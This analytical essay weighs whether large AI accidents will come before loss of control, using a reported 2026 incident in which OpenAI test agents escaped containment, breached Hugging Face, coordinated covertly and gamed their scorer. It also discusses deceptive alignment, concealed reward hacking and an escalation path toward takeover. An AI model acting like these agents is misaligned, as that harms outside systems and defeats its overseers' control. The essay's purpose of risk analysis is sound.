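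OpenAI has some evidence that these conditions mattered. After the breach, it built a test of how readily a model would attack infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, this tendency was more than 100 times weaker when models ran with the instructions and software that surround OpenAI's commercial models. OpenAI ran these experiments itself, and giving an agent a thousand times as many chances to misbehave would more than cancel the improvement. But the result suggests that ordinary users were in much less danger than Hugging Face was.

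Poor supervision also explains a lot of what happened. In July, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz denied that the model had worked hard to cover its tracks, writing in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* (thezvi) that "OpenAI just didn’t look". The later findings mostly support him. OpenAI had several chances to act before the breach. At the time of the 27 June alert, for example, staff found that agents were using the server to communicate, but they let the test continue.

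The weak point in this reading is that the fault lay in the model's training as well as in the test. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that cheating had increased over time. An agent that found an unauthorised shortcut sometimes got a reward for it, which made the next agent more likely to look for one. A better container would have protected Hugging Face, but the model would still have tended to cheat.

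### The case for calling it loss of control

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* lists most of these mitigating facts and argues that they do not change the diagnosis. The agents were, in a sense, only doing what OpenAI had told them to do, but researchers who worry about misaligned AI have long expected it to go wrong in just that way. In their standard thought experiment, an AI system with no wish to rebel is told to make as many paperclips as possible and destroys the world to do so.

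This is a good reply to anyone who thinks loss of control requires malice. It doesn't show that people had lost control in July, since an agent can pursue a goal in a terrible way and still stop when someone tells it to.

Stuart Russell called the July events "significant loss of control". He told a conference in November that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had come back and taken over a large part of OpenAI, according to Hindustan Times. That overstates what OpenAI reported. The agents gained control of a cluster in its research environment, and at least some of them ran on a different model from the one that led the attack on Hugging Face. Those agents used material that earlier ones had left behind, which is alarming because it means that ending the first group of agents had not ended the risk they created.

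Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, discussed the breach in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, where he also said that the risk of a takeover within three years was high. According to a summary published with the lectures by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, the breach followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. It differed mainly in that the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely.

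The comparison is fair for the early steps, since the agents escaped, found each other, divided up the work and gained control of computers that OpenAI used to run its tests. The investigators classified the motives of 100 agents and found that 66 were interested in obtaining credentials or infrastructure for general use. But a gang of human hackers would take most of the same steps, and few hackers want to overthrow a government. The two missing steps are what would turn a break-in into a takeover, so the resemblance is worrying only if agents could easily take them too.

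Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) quotes Christiano's warning that "future agents may end up treating humans as another obstacle" and then look for ways to overcome it. The agents in July already treated the scorer as an obstacle to overcome. A more capable agent on a longer task could notice that a person might switch it off and, by the same reasoning, treat that person as an obstacle too.

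There is a little evidence against this. One agent could have emailed a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, using an account it had no right to use. It asked the other agents for consent, one of them vetoed the email as social engineering, and the agent did not send it. Such restraint towards a person is striking during a large cyberattack, but this is only one case. Christiano's argument largely depends on whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, which Wijk and colleagues did not investigate because it was outside their agreement with OpenAI.

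In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano calls the harms from this and similar events "very small-scale", but says that much more powerful systems with the same faults might cause irreversible harm.

### How the breach fits the definitions

OpenAI neither intended nor expected its agents to attack anyone, so the breach was an accident, however reckless the test was.

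The agents' behaviour meets the first half of the definition of loss of control, because they acted against the intentions of the people responsible for them. Many wrote that they were doing so. The breach differs in this way from an ordinary software fault such as the CrowdStrike update, where the software had no representation of what its makers wanted.

The second half requires that people could not readily correct or stop the agents, and the evidence for this is mixed. OpenAI took eight weeks from the first unauthorised internet access to discover that its agents had attacked another company, and the discovery was partly luck. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so during its own investigation.

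People can be slow to detect a system's unauthorized actions and still be able to stop it. Within hours of understanding the problem on 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and closed the channels they used for messages. Neither investigation describes agents resisting the shutdown. When Hugging Face locked out the last agents on 13 July, several simply noted that their credentials no longer worked, and one decided to wait.

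The failed repair of early July is better evidence for loss of control. After finding that agents controlled the package server, OpenAI replaced it and closed the known weaknesses. Within two days of the tests restarting, agents had found another way online and rebuilt their message system. The people leading the response had not understood how much the agents were communicating, so they never tried to correct that behaviour, but they did try to contain the agents and failed. According to Hindustan Times, the UN's scientific panel on AI defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably "direct, constrain or stop" a system. OpenAI could not reliably constrain its agents during those two weeks in July.

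People may fail to stop an AI system because they aren't watching it, because it acts too quickly or because it resists. At OpenAI, the main reason was that nobody was watching closely enough. At PocketOS, the company that lost its database in April, the agent acted too quickly to be stopped. Only resistance is unique to loss of control, and none of these cases clearly shows an agent resisting a person who was trying to stop it, though the attempts to deceive the scorer come closest.

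### What the overlap does to counts

Most of the agent incidents of 2026 count as both accidents and losses of control, so it is hard to tell which is more common by sorting them.

| Incident | Did anyone intend harm? | Did the agent act against its overseers' intentions? | Why did people not prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS deletion, April | No | Yes | The agent acted within seconds |
| Hugging Face breach, July | No | Yes | OpenAI missed warnings, and its first repair failed |
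| Control of OpenAI's cluster, 19 July | No | Yes | Agents exploited weaknesses and material left by earlier agents |
| Email scripts, disclosed in November | No | Yes | The agent wrote the scripts but never ran them |

The ratio of accidents to losses of control depends mostly on how the two terms are defined. If every unintended harm is an accident, the three incidents that caused harm are all accidents. If every unauthorised action is a loss of control, all four incidents are losses of control. If loss of control requires an agent to resist people who are trying to stop it, none of the four qualifies.

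The number of incidents also depends on what counts as one. The events of July could be one incident, because they grew out of the same tests, or two, because the agents attacked two companies' systems. Counting agents instead would give about 700 for Hugging Face alone.

Even some of the people who worry most about AI takeover call it an accident. Christiano told his audience that the most likely single cause of death for most of them was "an AI accident", by which he meant a takeover. If a survey made experts choose between accidents and loss of control, either answer would misrepresent his view.

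It is more useful to record separately whether anyone intended the harm, whether the system acted against its overseers' intentions, what happened when people tried to stop it, and whether anyone depended on the system. Only a small number of staff used the OpenAI research model, no essential service depended on it, and OpenAI could shut it down without cutting anyone off. The July breach was therefore an accident, but not one from dependence, so in a comparison between dependence and loss of control, it is evidence about loss of control.

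## Should we expect large accidents before loss of control?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face did little lasting damage, and no failure of an AI system in ordinary use has clearly been a major technological failure either. The record therefore doesn't show which kind of harm will reach a large scale first. People who expect it to be accidents usually rely on some version of this argument:

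1. A large accident requires only that many people use unreliable AI systems.
2. A takeover requires AI systems far more capable than today's.
3. Small harms are more frequent than large ones.
4. Therefore, large accidents will come before loss of control.

Large accidents require more than the first premise implies. Millions of people already use chatbots that make mistakes, and most of the damage is small. A large accident usually also requires dependence on AI or a fault that spreads, and dependence takes years to develop.

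The second premise is true of takeover, but the conclusion is about loss of control, which can be less severe. Suppose a group of agents spread across the internet and did $2 billion of damage before people removed them. That would be a large loss of control but far from a takeover, and it might not require agents much more capable than those of July 2026. The argument therefore compares a moderately bad accident with the worst possible loss of control.

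It also relies on the unstated premise that society will come to depend on AI before AI becomes capable enough for a large loss of control. Most of the disagreement is about this premise.

### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, written by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the best-known case for expecting gradual change. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in charge. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products, and both from the slow process of changing how organisations work. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity's benefits did not show up in the productivity statistics. Factories gained little until their owners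 rearranged them around production lines.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They examined about 50 uses of software that predicts how people will behave, such as scoring the risk that someone will commit a crime, and found that most rely on decades-old statistical methods. Self-driving cars took more than 20 years to develop because companies had to show that testing was safe at each stage before expanding it.

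Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people and organisations to keep control of AI. They predict that supervising it will become a growing share of human work, mainly because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be profitable. A person who has to approve every action will soon approve everything without looking, but operators can supervise a system in other ways, such as auditing it, limiting what it has access to, or installing a circuit breaker that stops it when it crosses a threshold.

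Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think that developers and the companies that use AI should prevent accidents, that the market will often give those companies enough reason to, and that regulators should fill the gaps. For example, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead of other self-driving car companies, while Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise closed. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media did not follow this pattern, because it is hard to trace a social harm to a particular product. Rare failures that hit many firms at once may be more like social media than self-driving cars, because customers cannot choose the safer firm as taxi passengers can. A patient cannot tell which hospital's software will fail in ten years' time.

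They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. It means that an advanced AI system does enormous harm by acting against the intent of its developer or user. They call a risk speculative if further research could show that it is zero. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then settled whether it was on course to hit. No measurement could settle the risk of nuclear war in the same way.

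"AI as Normal Technology" questions the risk from misalignment because organisations test systems on minor tasks before trusting them with major ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it ran red lights or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. The July breach partly supports this, since the agents misbehaved during a test. But the test itself harmed another company, so testing is not always safe.

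Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, large accidents may not be near. If hospitals and power companies adopt AI slowly, they will also be slow to depend on it. Their theory implies that a large loss of control is unlikely, and this is its main support for the claim that large accidents will come first.

### Objections and a later revision

Critics accept much of this. *AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong post, agrees that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this does not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a version in the author's newsletter, adds that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. The journalist Derek Thompson also accepts their view of jobs, but he doesn't accept their view of risk because AI systems develop abilities that surprise even their developers.

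In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan replied to Thompson that their argument about slow adoption applied to jobs, not misuse, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. In their view, the risk of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, so they want governments to strengthen the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids.

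They were writing about human attackers, but the point also applies to AI systems that act against their operators. Slow adoption protects people from an AI system only if the system needs their cooperation to get access, and the agents in July got into Hugging Face without such cooperation.

Narayanan has also changed how he describes self-improvement. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, and that this would be true even if AI systems improved themselves. In a July 2026 keynote, published as *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defended the normal-technology framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave self-improvement as an example of one. He said he was not very worried about it.

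In September, Narayanan argued that the danger lies in fully automated self-improvement, which would remove people from AI research. In his view, companies can hand AI any task they can specify, but people still do the work between those tasks, which is hard to specify. Relying on people slows research, but it also gives them regular chances to see what is happening and intervene. He suggests that regulators focus on preventing full automation of this research.

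So he expects AI to behave like a normal technology as long as people remain part of AI research. He and his critics now disagree mainly about how long that will last.

### Do small harms show how often large ones happen?

The third premise has a mathematical version. The losses from many kinds of disaster roughly follow a power law, in which the frequency of events larger than x is proportional to

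1/x^k.

If the exponent k is 1, an event a thousand times larger is a thousand times rarer. If AI accidents costing more than $1 million happened 100 times a year, those costing more than $1 billion would happen about once in ten years, and those costing more than $1 trillion about once in 10,000 years.

The result depends heavily on the exponent, k. If k were 0.5, an event a thousand times larger would be only about 32 times rarer, so billion-dollar accidents would happen about three times a year. Nobody has good enough data to estimate k for AI accidents, because the incident databases count reports, not losses.

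A power law also supports the ordering claim only if the same process produces both accidents and loss of control. A city's record of small kitchen fires can help estimate how often a fire will destroy a whole street, because large fires usually begin as small ones. The record can't be used to predict when the dam above the city will burst, which has different causes.

Accidents from dependence and loss of control share some causes. Competition leads companies to cut testing, and an agent with too much access can delete a database or evade its operators' control. But they are different kinds of failure. A cooling failure at a data centre could stop work at a thousand hospitals without any AI system resisting human control.

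The premise is more convincing when it compares small losses of control with large ones. Christiano told BetaKit that harms like those of July might become irreversible if the systems were very powerful and companies had trained them on a wider range of tasks. If so, small and large losses of control come from the same faults in training, and the small ones should come first, as they have. But he also warns that the systems will become more powerful, and a curve fitted to the incidents of 2026 would describe only that year's models.

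### A race between two rates

A simple model avoids the assumption that both harms come from one process. Suppose large accidents happen at a constant yearly rate a, and losses of control that do at least as much damage happen independently at a constant yearly rate c. In any short period, the chance of each event is proportional to its rate. The probability that an accident comes first is therefore

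a/(a + c).

If the rate of large accidents, a, is 0.20 a year, or one every five years on average, and the rate of loss of control, c, is 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years, the probability that an accident comes first is 0.20/0.22, or about 91 per cent. These rates are invented to illustrate the argument.

Most of the 91 per cent reflects how much more likely accidents are than loss of control, rather than how much earlier they come. Over ten years, the same rates give an 81 per cent chance that an accident comes first, an 8 per cent chance that loss of control comes first and an 11 per cent chance that neither happens. In most of the cases where an accident comes first, no loss of control happens in the decade. The claim that accidents come before loss of control is about the cases where both happen, and when both happen within ten years, the accident comes first in 64 per cent of cases.

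The model also assumes that neither rate changes, but c will probably rise as AI becomes more capable. The next table keeps a at 0.20 and gives the probability that an accident comes first, with no time limit.

| How c changes | c starts at 0.02 | c starts at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 91% | 67% |
| Doubles every two years | 71% | 47% |
| Doubles every year | 57% | 37% |

If c starts at 0.02 and doubles every year, it overtakes the accident rate after a little more than three years. An accident is still slightly more likely to come first, because the accident rate is higher until then.

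The answer depends on how fast c rises compared with a. If companies came to rely on AI so quickly that a also doubled every year, the answer would return to 91 per cent, although both events would probably come sooner.

Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that the true risk of catastrophic misalignment might be zero can average over the possibilities. Suppose an official thinks there is an even chance that c will stay at zero and an even chance that it starts at 0.10 and doubles every year. An accident is certain to come first in the first case and has a 37 per cent chance of coming first in the second, so her overall probability is about 69 per cent. Evidence that loss of control is a real possibility would lower that figure.

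### Could capability grow faster than dependence?

The main argument for a fast rise in c is that AI companies can improve their models without waiting for anyone else to adopt them. In his first Hinton Lecture, on 9 November 2026, Christiano put much of the risk of takeover more than a year away but said there was also "material risk in the immediate future". He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and a president could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He thought the chance of a takeover would be about 50% if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped the real chance was much lower, because he did not expect them to go that fast.

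Christiano starts from the companies' plan to have AI do the research that their engineers now do. If this works, each improvement speeds up the next, a process called recursive self-improvement. Part of his evidence, reported in Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), is a Center for AI Safety test made up of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. The share of jobs that AI systems completed acceptably rose from under 2 per cent to about 40 per cent in the year to November. Over two months, he raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration from 50 per cent to about two-thirds, though he had low confidence in the data.

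He also argued that AI had advanced mathematics more in October 2026 than in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if the same happened in machine learning. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he acknowledged that machine learning is messier than mathematics and needs more computing power for experiments, but said it attracts far more investment.

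The most direct evidence of acceleration comes from a METR study of Anthropic. *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, quotes METR's finding that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty.

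Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted what METR considered the most useful evidence, reportedly to stop other companies copying its methods. Anthropic also commissioned the study shortly before selling shares to the public. Sceptics, including David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, questioned the study's rigour or pointed out that spending on computing power had grown even faster than the models' abilities. If spending explains most of the gain, the acceleration will end when companies can no longer increase their budgets so quickly.

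A forecast by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, bears more directly on the ordering claim because it does not involve an AI takeover. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) imagines a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face but more capable. He worries that within six to 12 months of September 2026, such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would far exceed the billion-dollar threshold, and it could happen before hospitals or power companies had become much more dependent on AI.

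But Amodei described what a swarm could do, without predicting that one would do it or giving a probability. Someone would also have to run the agents without containing them properly, as OpenAI did in July, and companies have had a strong warning against that.

One reply is that AI still contributes too little to AI research for runaway self-improvement. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In the simplest version, each gain in AI's abilities leads to a further gain r times as large. If r is 0.2, a gain of 10 points leads to another 2, then 0.4, and the total never exceeds 12.5. If r is 1 or more, the gains never shrink. Naam admits that forecasters have often underestimated AI progress and that he may be doing the same.

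Narayanan replied with an example from software engineering. A year earlier, many people had expected the amount of software to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams reached that point but released software only moderately faster. Research may be similar, because choosing a good question and judging the answer can take as long as running the experiment.

These replies are good reasons to doubt that AI will improve explosively, but the risk of loss of control could catch up with the risk of large accidents even without explosive improvement. In the table, loss of control only had to become twice as likely each year. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power is more useful here. However capable an AI system becomes, it still has to obtain computers, money or equipment to do great harm, and people can make these harder to get. That protection will be only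 as good as the least secure organisations that hold these resources, and in July the agents took control of computers belonging to OpenAI.

### What the forecasts imply about the order

Infobae, citing Gizmodo, reported that in September Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three. He called these figures personal judgments. A constant annual risk of 4 per cent would add up to about 11.5 per cent over three years, so he apparently expects the annual risk to rise, though not very steeply.

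Someone can accept these figures and still hold the ordering claim. A 4 per cent chance in a year corresponds to a c of about 0.04. If a is 0.20 and both rates are constant, the probability that an accident comes first is 83 per cent. But Christiano's estimate covers only catastrophic losses of control, while c also includes smaller ones that do a billion dollars of damage. Someone who trusts his judgment should therefore use a higher c.

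By November Christiano sounded more worried. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was more like 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and significantly more than 10 per cent if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions that would slow them down. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost everything) within a year if there was no slowdown. Mowshowitz, who summarises the interview in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, writes that developers will probably not slow down significantly, so the higher risk would apply. If the risk is 10 per cent a year and rates stay constant, the chance that an accident comes first falls to about 66 per cent. It is lower if the risk is higher or rises over time.

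Christiano stresses that any such number is subjective, because nobody has a quantitative model of takeover or a set of similar past events to learn from. A low number is subjective for the same reason. Gizmodo pointed out that some AI safety organisations raise money and benefit from a sense of urgency, but said it would be cynical to consider only that.

These risks also depend on what companies and governments do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments and outside evaluators, limit how fast AI progresses, and prevent AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves. If such rules kept c low, accidents would be more likely to come before loss of control, even though the chance of an accident would not rise.

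As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thinks that Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. If it took six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level, as he assumes for the sake of argument, the waiting periods would add 84 days in total. That could be enough time to investigate one alarming test result, but it is very little time to learn how to control a new kind of system.

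### Would a system planning to take control fail visibly first?

An AI system that was planning to take control would have good reason to behave well until its developers could no longer stop it, because if it misbehaved visibly, they could retrain it or shut it down. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. People who expect small losses of control before large ones assume instead that dangerous systems will reveal themselves early. Deceptive alignment would make small incidents rarer just as the danger grew, so several years with few incidents would be weak evidence of safety.

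Training could have a similar effect even if no system had a long-term plan. Christiano argues that current methods produce models that pursue high scores, and that when developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. A developer who tests only for known kinds of cheating would see incidents fall without knowing whether the models had stopped cheating or had only become harder to catch. Christiano also expects large parts of AI development to become extremely hard for people to follow before long, so they would have to rely on AI systems to check other AI systems.

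The podcast discussion describes how hidden cheating could escalate. If a task is hard enough, an AI system may get its best score by taking over the computers that do the scoring. To avoid discovery, it may then have to compromise more of the company's systems, and eventually systems outside the company.

Mowshowitz lists several ways this process could stop early. The system might stop once it had its reward, or decide that going further was too risky, or people might notice before the damage was irreversible. The agents in July got partway through the process but did little to hide their reasoning from people.

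In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem. Developers can inspect a model's internal workings, test it repeatedly and use other AI systems to detect deception, while the model has no such access to its developers. They also note that deception is already a standard part of safety testing. These advantages are real, but they help only if developers use them in time, and OpenAI did not do so in July.

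Concealment matters less to the ordering claim than to claims about safety, because it does not delay most accidents. Hiding a model's aims does not prevent a contractor from installing a faulty router or a supplier's data centre from overheating. But concealment can make c look lower than it is. An official who estimated c from visible incidents would then overestimate the chance that an accident comes first, and would probably learn of the mistake too late.

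A deceptive system might also make accidents slightly rarer for a while, since it would have reason to gain trust by doing its work well. People would then depend on it more.

### Could better AI prevent large accidents?

AI may also lower the accident rate in more ordinary ways. A good model might have noticed the mismatch in CrowdStrike's update before the company released it. A lower rate would make the world safer, but it would also weaken the case for expecting an accident first. If better AI reduced a from 0.20 to 0.05 while c stayed at 0.02, the chance that an accident would come first would fall from 91 to 71 per cent.

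The accident rate could still rise, because companies give better systems more to do. If a model makes half as many errors per task but companies give it four times as many important tasks, the total number of errors doubles.

Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to expect different accident rates in different industries. They describe a gap between capability and reliability, in which AI can do a task impressively but still fails too often to be left unsupervised. In aviation, regilators have held AI to the existing safety standards, so it will probably not be used until the gap has closed. A company can use an agent to manage its own servers before then, because no such rule applies.

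They also point out that institutions learn from accidents. In the Flash Crash of 2010, share prices collapsed within minutes, and automated trading is thought to have played a part. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers that halt trading. This is a good reason to expect fewer accidents later, but the ordering claim is about the first large accident, and lessons from that accident cannot prevent it.

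### How much depends on timelines

The answer changes most with the date at which AI becomes capable of a large loss of control. Suppose that such an event is impossible until that date, T years from now, and then follows almost at once. The probability that a large accident comes first is then the probability that one happens within T years, which at a constant accident rate is

1 − e^(−aT).

| Years until AI is capable of a large loss of control | One accident every 5 years (a = 0.20) | One every 20 years (a = 0.05) |
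|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 5% |
| 2 | 33% | 10% |
| 5 | 63% | 22% |
| 10 | 86% | 39% |
| 20 | 98% | 63% |

The model's assumptions are unfavorable to the claim that large accidents come first, because a capable system might behave well or stay contained for years. But the model shows that wide use of unreliable AI is not enough to make accidents come first, since there must also be enough time for them to happen before loss of control.

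Forecasts of when such AI will arrive differ greatly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates when there will be an "automated coder", an AI system so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In an update for the first quarter of 2026, the group's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median estimate from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the group had switched to a newer version of METR's measurements and added recently tested models.

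An automated coder might not be able to escape human control, so this date is probably too early to use as T. But Kokotajlo made the forecast before the acceleration that Amodei and Christiano say they have seen since the summer.

Christiano now expects powerful AI much sooner than he once did. In an interview from before he joined the US government in 2024, which Patel summarised in *Preventing an AI takeover*, Christiano put the chance of very powerful AI at 15 per cent by 2030 and 40 per cent by 2040. He may have meant a different milestone from the superintelligence he discussed in November 2026, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But he told Patel in the later interview that his most obvious past mistake was to underestimate how fast AI would progress.

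The philosopher Toby Ord expects a longer wait. In a July 2026 podcast, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he argues that transformative AI is likely a decade away and that self-improvement may not work at all. He also recommends broad timelines, which spread the probability of its arrival over many years. Someone who follows that advice should also not be confident about whether large accidents will come before loss of control.

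If AI became capable of a large loss of control in mid-2028, about 18 months from now, the chance of a large accident coming first would be 26 per cent under the model, assuming one accident every five years. If it took a decade, the chance would be 86 per cent. Weighting the two dates equally gives 56 per cent, and allowing for a delay between the capability and the event would raise that figure. A large accident is somewhat more likely than not to come first, but confidence in that order depends mostly on believing that very capable AI is still many years away.

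## How severe could accidents from dependence become, and how likely are they?

The rate of one large accident every five years was only an assumption, and it covers very different events. Conventional software already contributes to a major failure every year or two, and people usually recover within days. For an accident to kill a million people, several limits that have kept outages short so far would have to fail.

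### What usually keeps an outage short

When an automated system fails, operators can often do its work by hand. In December 2015, hackers took over the controls of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers manually, restoring power within about six hours. The attack was misuse, but the crews could have restored power the same way after an accident. A distributor that had removed its manual controls, or no longer had enough staff who could use them, would have had to repair its computers first.

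Repair is also usually quick, because software faults rarely break equipment. When the grid in Spain and Portugal collapsed on 28 April 2025, trains stopped and many shops could not take cards. But the power stations could still run, and nearly everyone had electricity again by the next morning.

Separation between services helps too. Hospitals have generators, phone masts have batteries and shops can take cash, so they can keep running for hours or days when another service fails. But services are sometimes less separate than they appear. On 8 July 2022, a faulty network change at Rogers, a Canadian telecoms company, cut off more than 12 million customers for about a day. Debit payments failed across the country because the payment network Interac relied on Rogers, and some people could not reach the emergency services. Rogers' engineers struggled to find the fault because their management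 tools ran over the network that had failed.

Power, communications and payments are the worst services to lose together, because people need each of them to restore the others. Engineers restarting a grid have to coordinate by phone, phone masts need power once their batteries run down, and companies that deliver generator fuel expect payment. If all three services relied on the same AI system and it failed, their backups would all start running down at once. It is hard to see how this could happen today, because control rooms, phone networks and banks do not run on one model. It would be more plausible if they all handed their operations to AI agents from the same few providers.

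An outage also does more harm if it happens during another crisis. In February 2021, a severe freeze in Texas raised demand for electricity and disabled power stations and gas wells. Some of the power cuts then hit gas facilities, which reduced the fuel supply to power stations. The state officially counted 246 deaths. The grid came within five minutes of a total collapse that could have taken weeks to repair. If the operators had relied on an AI system to decide which areas to cut off, and the system had performed badly in weather unlike any in its training data, they would have had only those few minutes to notice the problem.

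### A blackout that lasts for weeks

*Business Blackout* (2015), a report by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies, describes a detailed scenario of a cascade. Attackers spread malware through the control rooms of power stations in the north-eastern United States and use it to destroy 50 generators. The regional grid becomes unstable and shuts down, and 93 million people lose power. Some areas get power back within 24 hours, but others wait for weeks. Water pumps stop, ports close, transport breaks down, and more people die as health and safety systems fail. Lloyd's estimated the cost to the US economy at $243 billion, and at more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version.

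This blackout is misuse because attackers cause it, but the later steps would be much the same after an accident. The generators here are broken, whereas in Arnold and Toner's example of a utility whose software shuts down its power stations, the stations still work and staff can restart them within hours. To cause an outage lasting weeks, an AI system would have to damage equipment that is slow to replace, which normally means defeating the separate protective devices that disconnect a machine before it burns out.

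Past blackouts give a rough idea of how many people would die. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that the 2003 blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City, where about 8 million people lost power for a little over a day. That is roughly ten deaths per million people for each day without power. At that rate, about 13,000 people would die if all 93 million people in the Lloyd's scenario lost power for two weeks, and a million would die if the whole United States lost power for nearly ten months.

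The rate could rise as water and generator fuel ran out. If it rose tenfold, a nationwide blackout would kill a million Americans in about a month. Puerto Rico's experience is some evidence against such a steep rise. Hurricane Maria destroyed its grid in September 2017, and full repair took most of a year. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths by the end of February 2018, or between five and six per million residents per day. If about half the residents lacked power on an average day, the rate per person without power was close to New York's, even including deaths caused by the hurricane itself. But the mainland sent Puerto Rico fuel, generators and repair crews, and a country without power anywhere would have to get them from abroad.

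A blackout that kills thousands of people and costs hundreds of billions of dollars is therefore a realistic worst case for a failure of this kind. To kill a million people, a blackout would have to cover a continent, last for months and keep outside help from arriving.

### Finance

Decisions in finance and military command take seconds or minutes, so these limits have less time to take effect after a fault. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts on AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts judged finance and national security to be among the most vulnerable sectors across the risks they considered.

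The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, warned in a November 2024 report on AI that if many firms use the same models and data, their trading, lending and pricing could become more correlated, which would amplify stress in the markets. It listed dependence on a small number of suppliers as a separate weakness. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee gave a similar warning in April 2025, and added that a trading model might learn that it profits from crises and act to make them more likely without being told to.

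When many AI trading models respond to a falling price by selling, they push the price down further. Lenders then demand more collateral, which forces firms that had not planned to sell to do so too. Something like this happened without modern AI in August 2007, when several hedge funds with similar statistical strategies lost heavily within days, apparently because one large fund had begun to sell.

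AI trading may not become uniform, because a fund earns little by making the same trades as everyone else. Fund managers therefore have an incentive to build models that behave differently, while a hospital buying triage software has no such incentive. The 2007 losses suggest that this incentive is not enough to keep funds from making similar trades, since the funds that lost money were also trying to beat one another.

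Fast automated trading also makes a single firm's error expensive. In August 2012, old code that the American trading firm Knight Capital had left on one server started sending unintended orders, and the firm lost about $440 million in 45 minutes.

Finance also has an unusual safeguard, because exchanges can halt trading or cancel obviously mistaken trades. Central banks can also lend to firms that run short of cash. In the Flash Crash of 2010, nearly $1 trillion of market value disappeared, and most of it came back within the hour. An AI trading accident could easily pass a $1 billion damage threshold, depending on whether temporary losses count, but it would be unlikely to kill many people directly. It would be more dangerous if payment systems failed, because people cannot wait long to buy food and medicine.

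### Military command

Paul Scharre, a military analyst Dietterich cites, describes a "flash war" in which two sides' autonomous weapons react to each other faster than their commanders can follow. He compares it to a flash crash in financial markets, except that there is no exchange to halt the fighting as one can halt trading.

In the closest historical case, on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the satellite system's false alarm. Petrov could overrule the system because he had his own idea of what an attack would look like. An officer who had always relied on software to combine the radar, satellite and intelligence reports might have nothing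 to compare its conclusion with, and might accept it, as the Patriot operators did in 2003.

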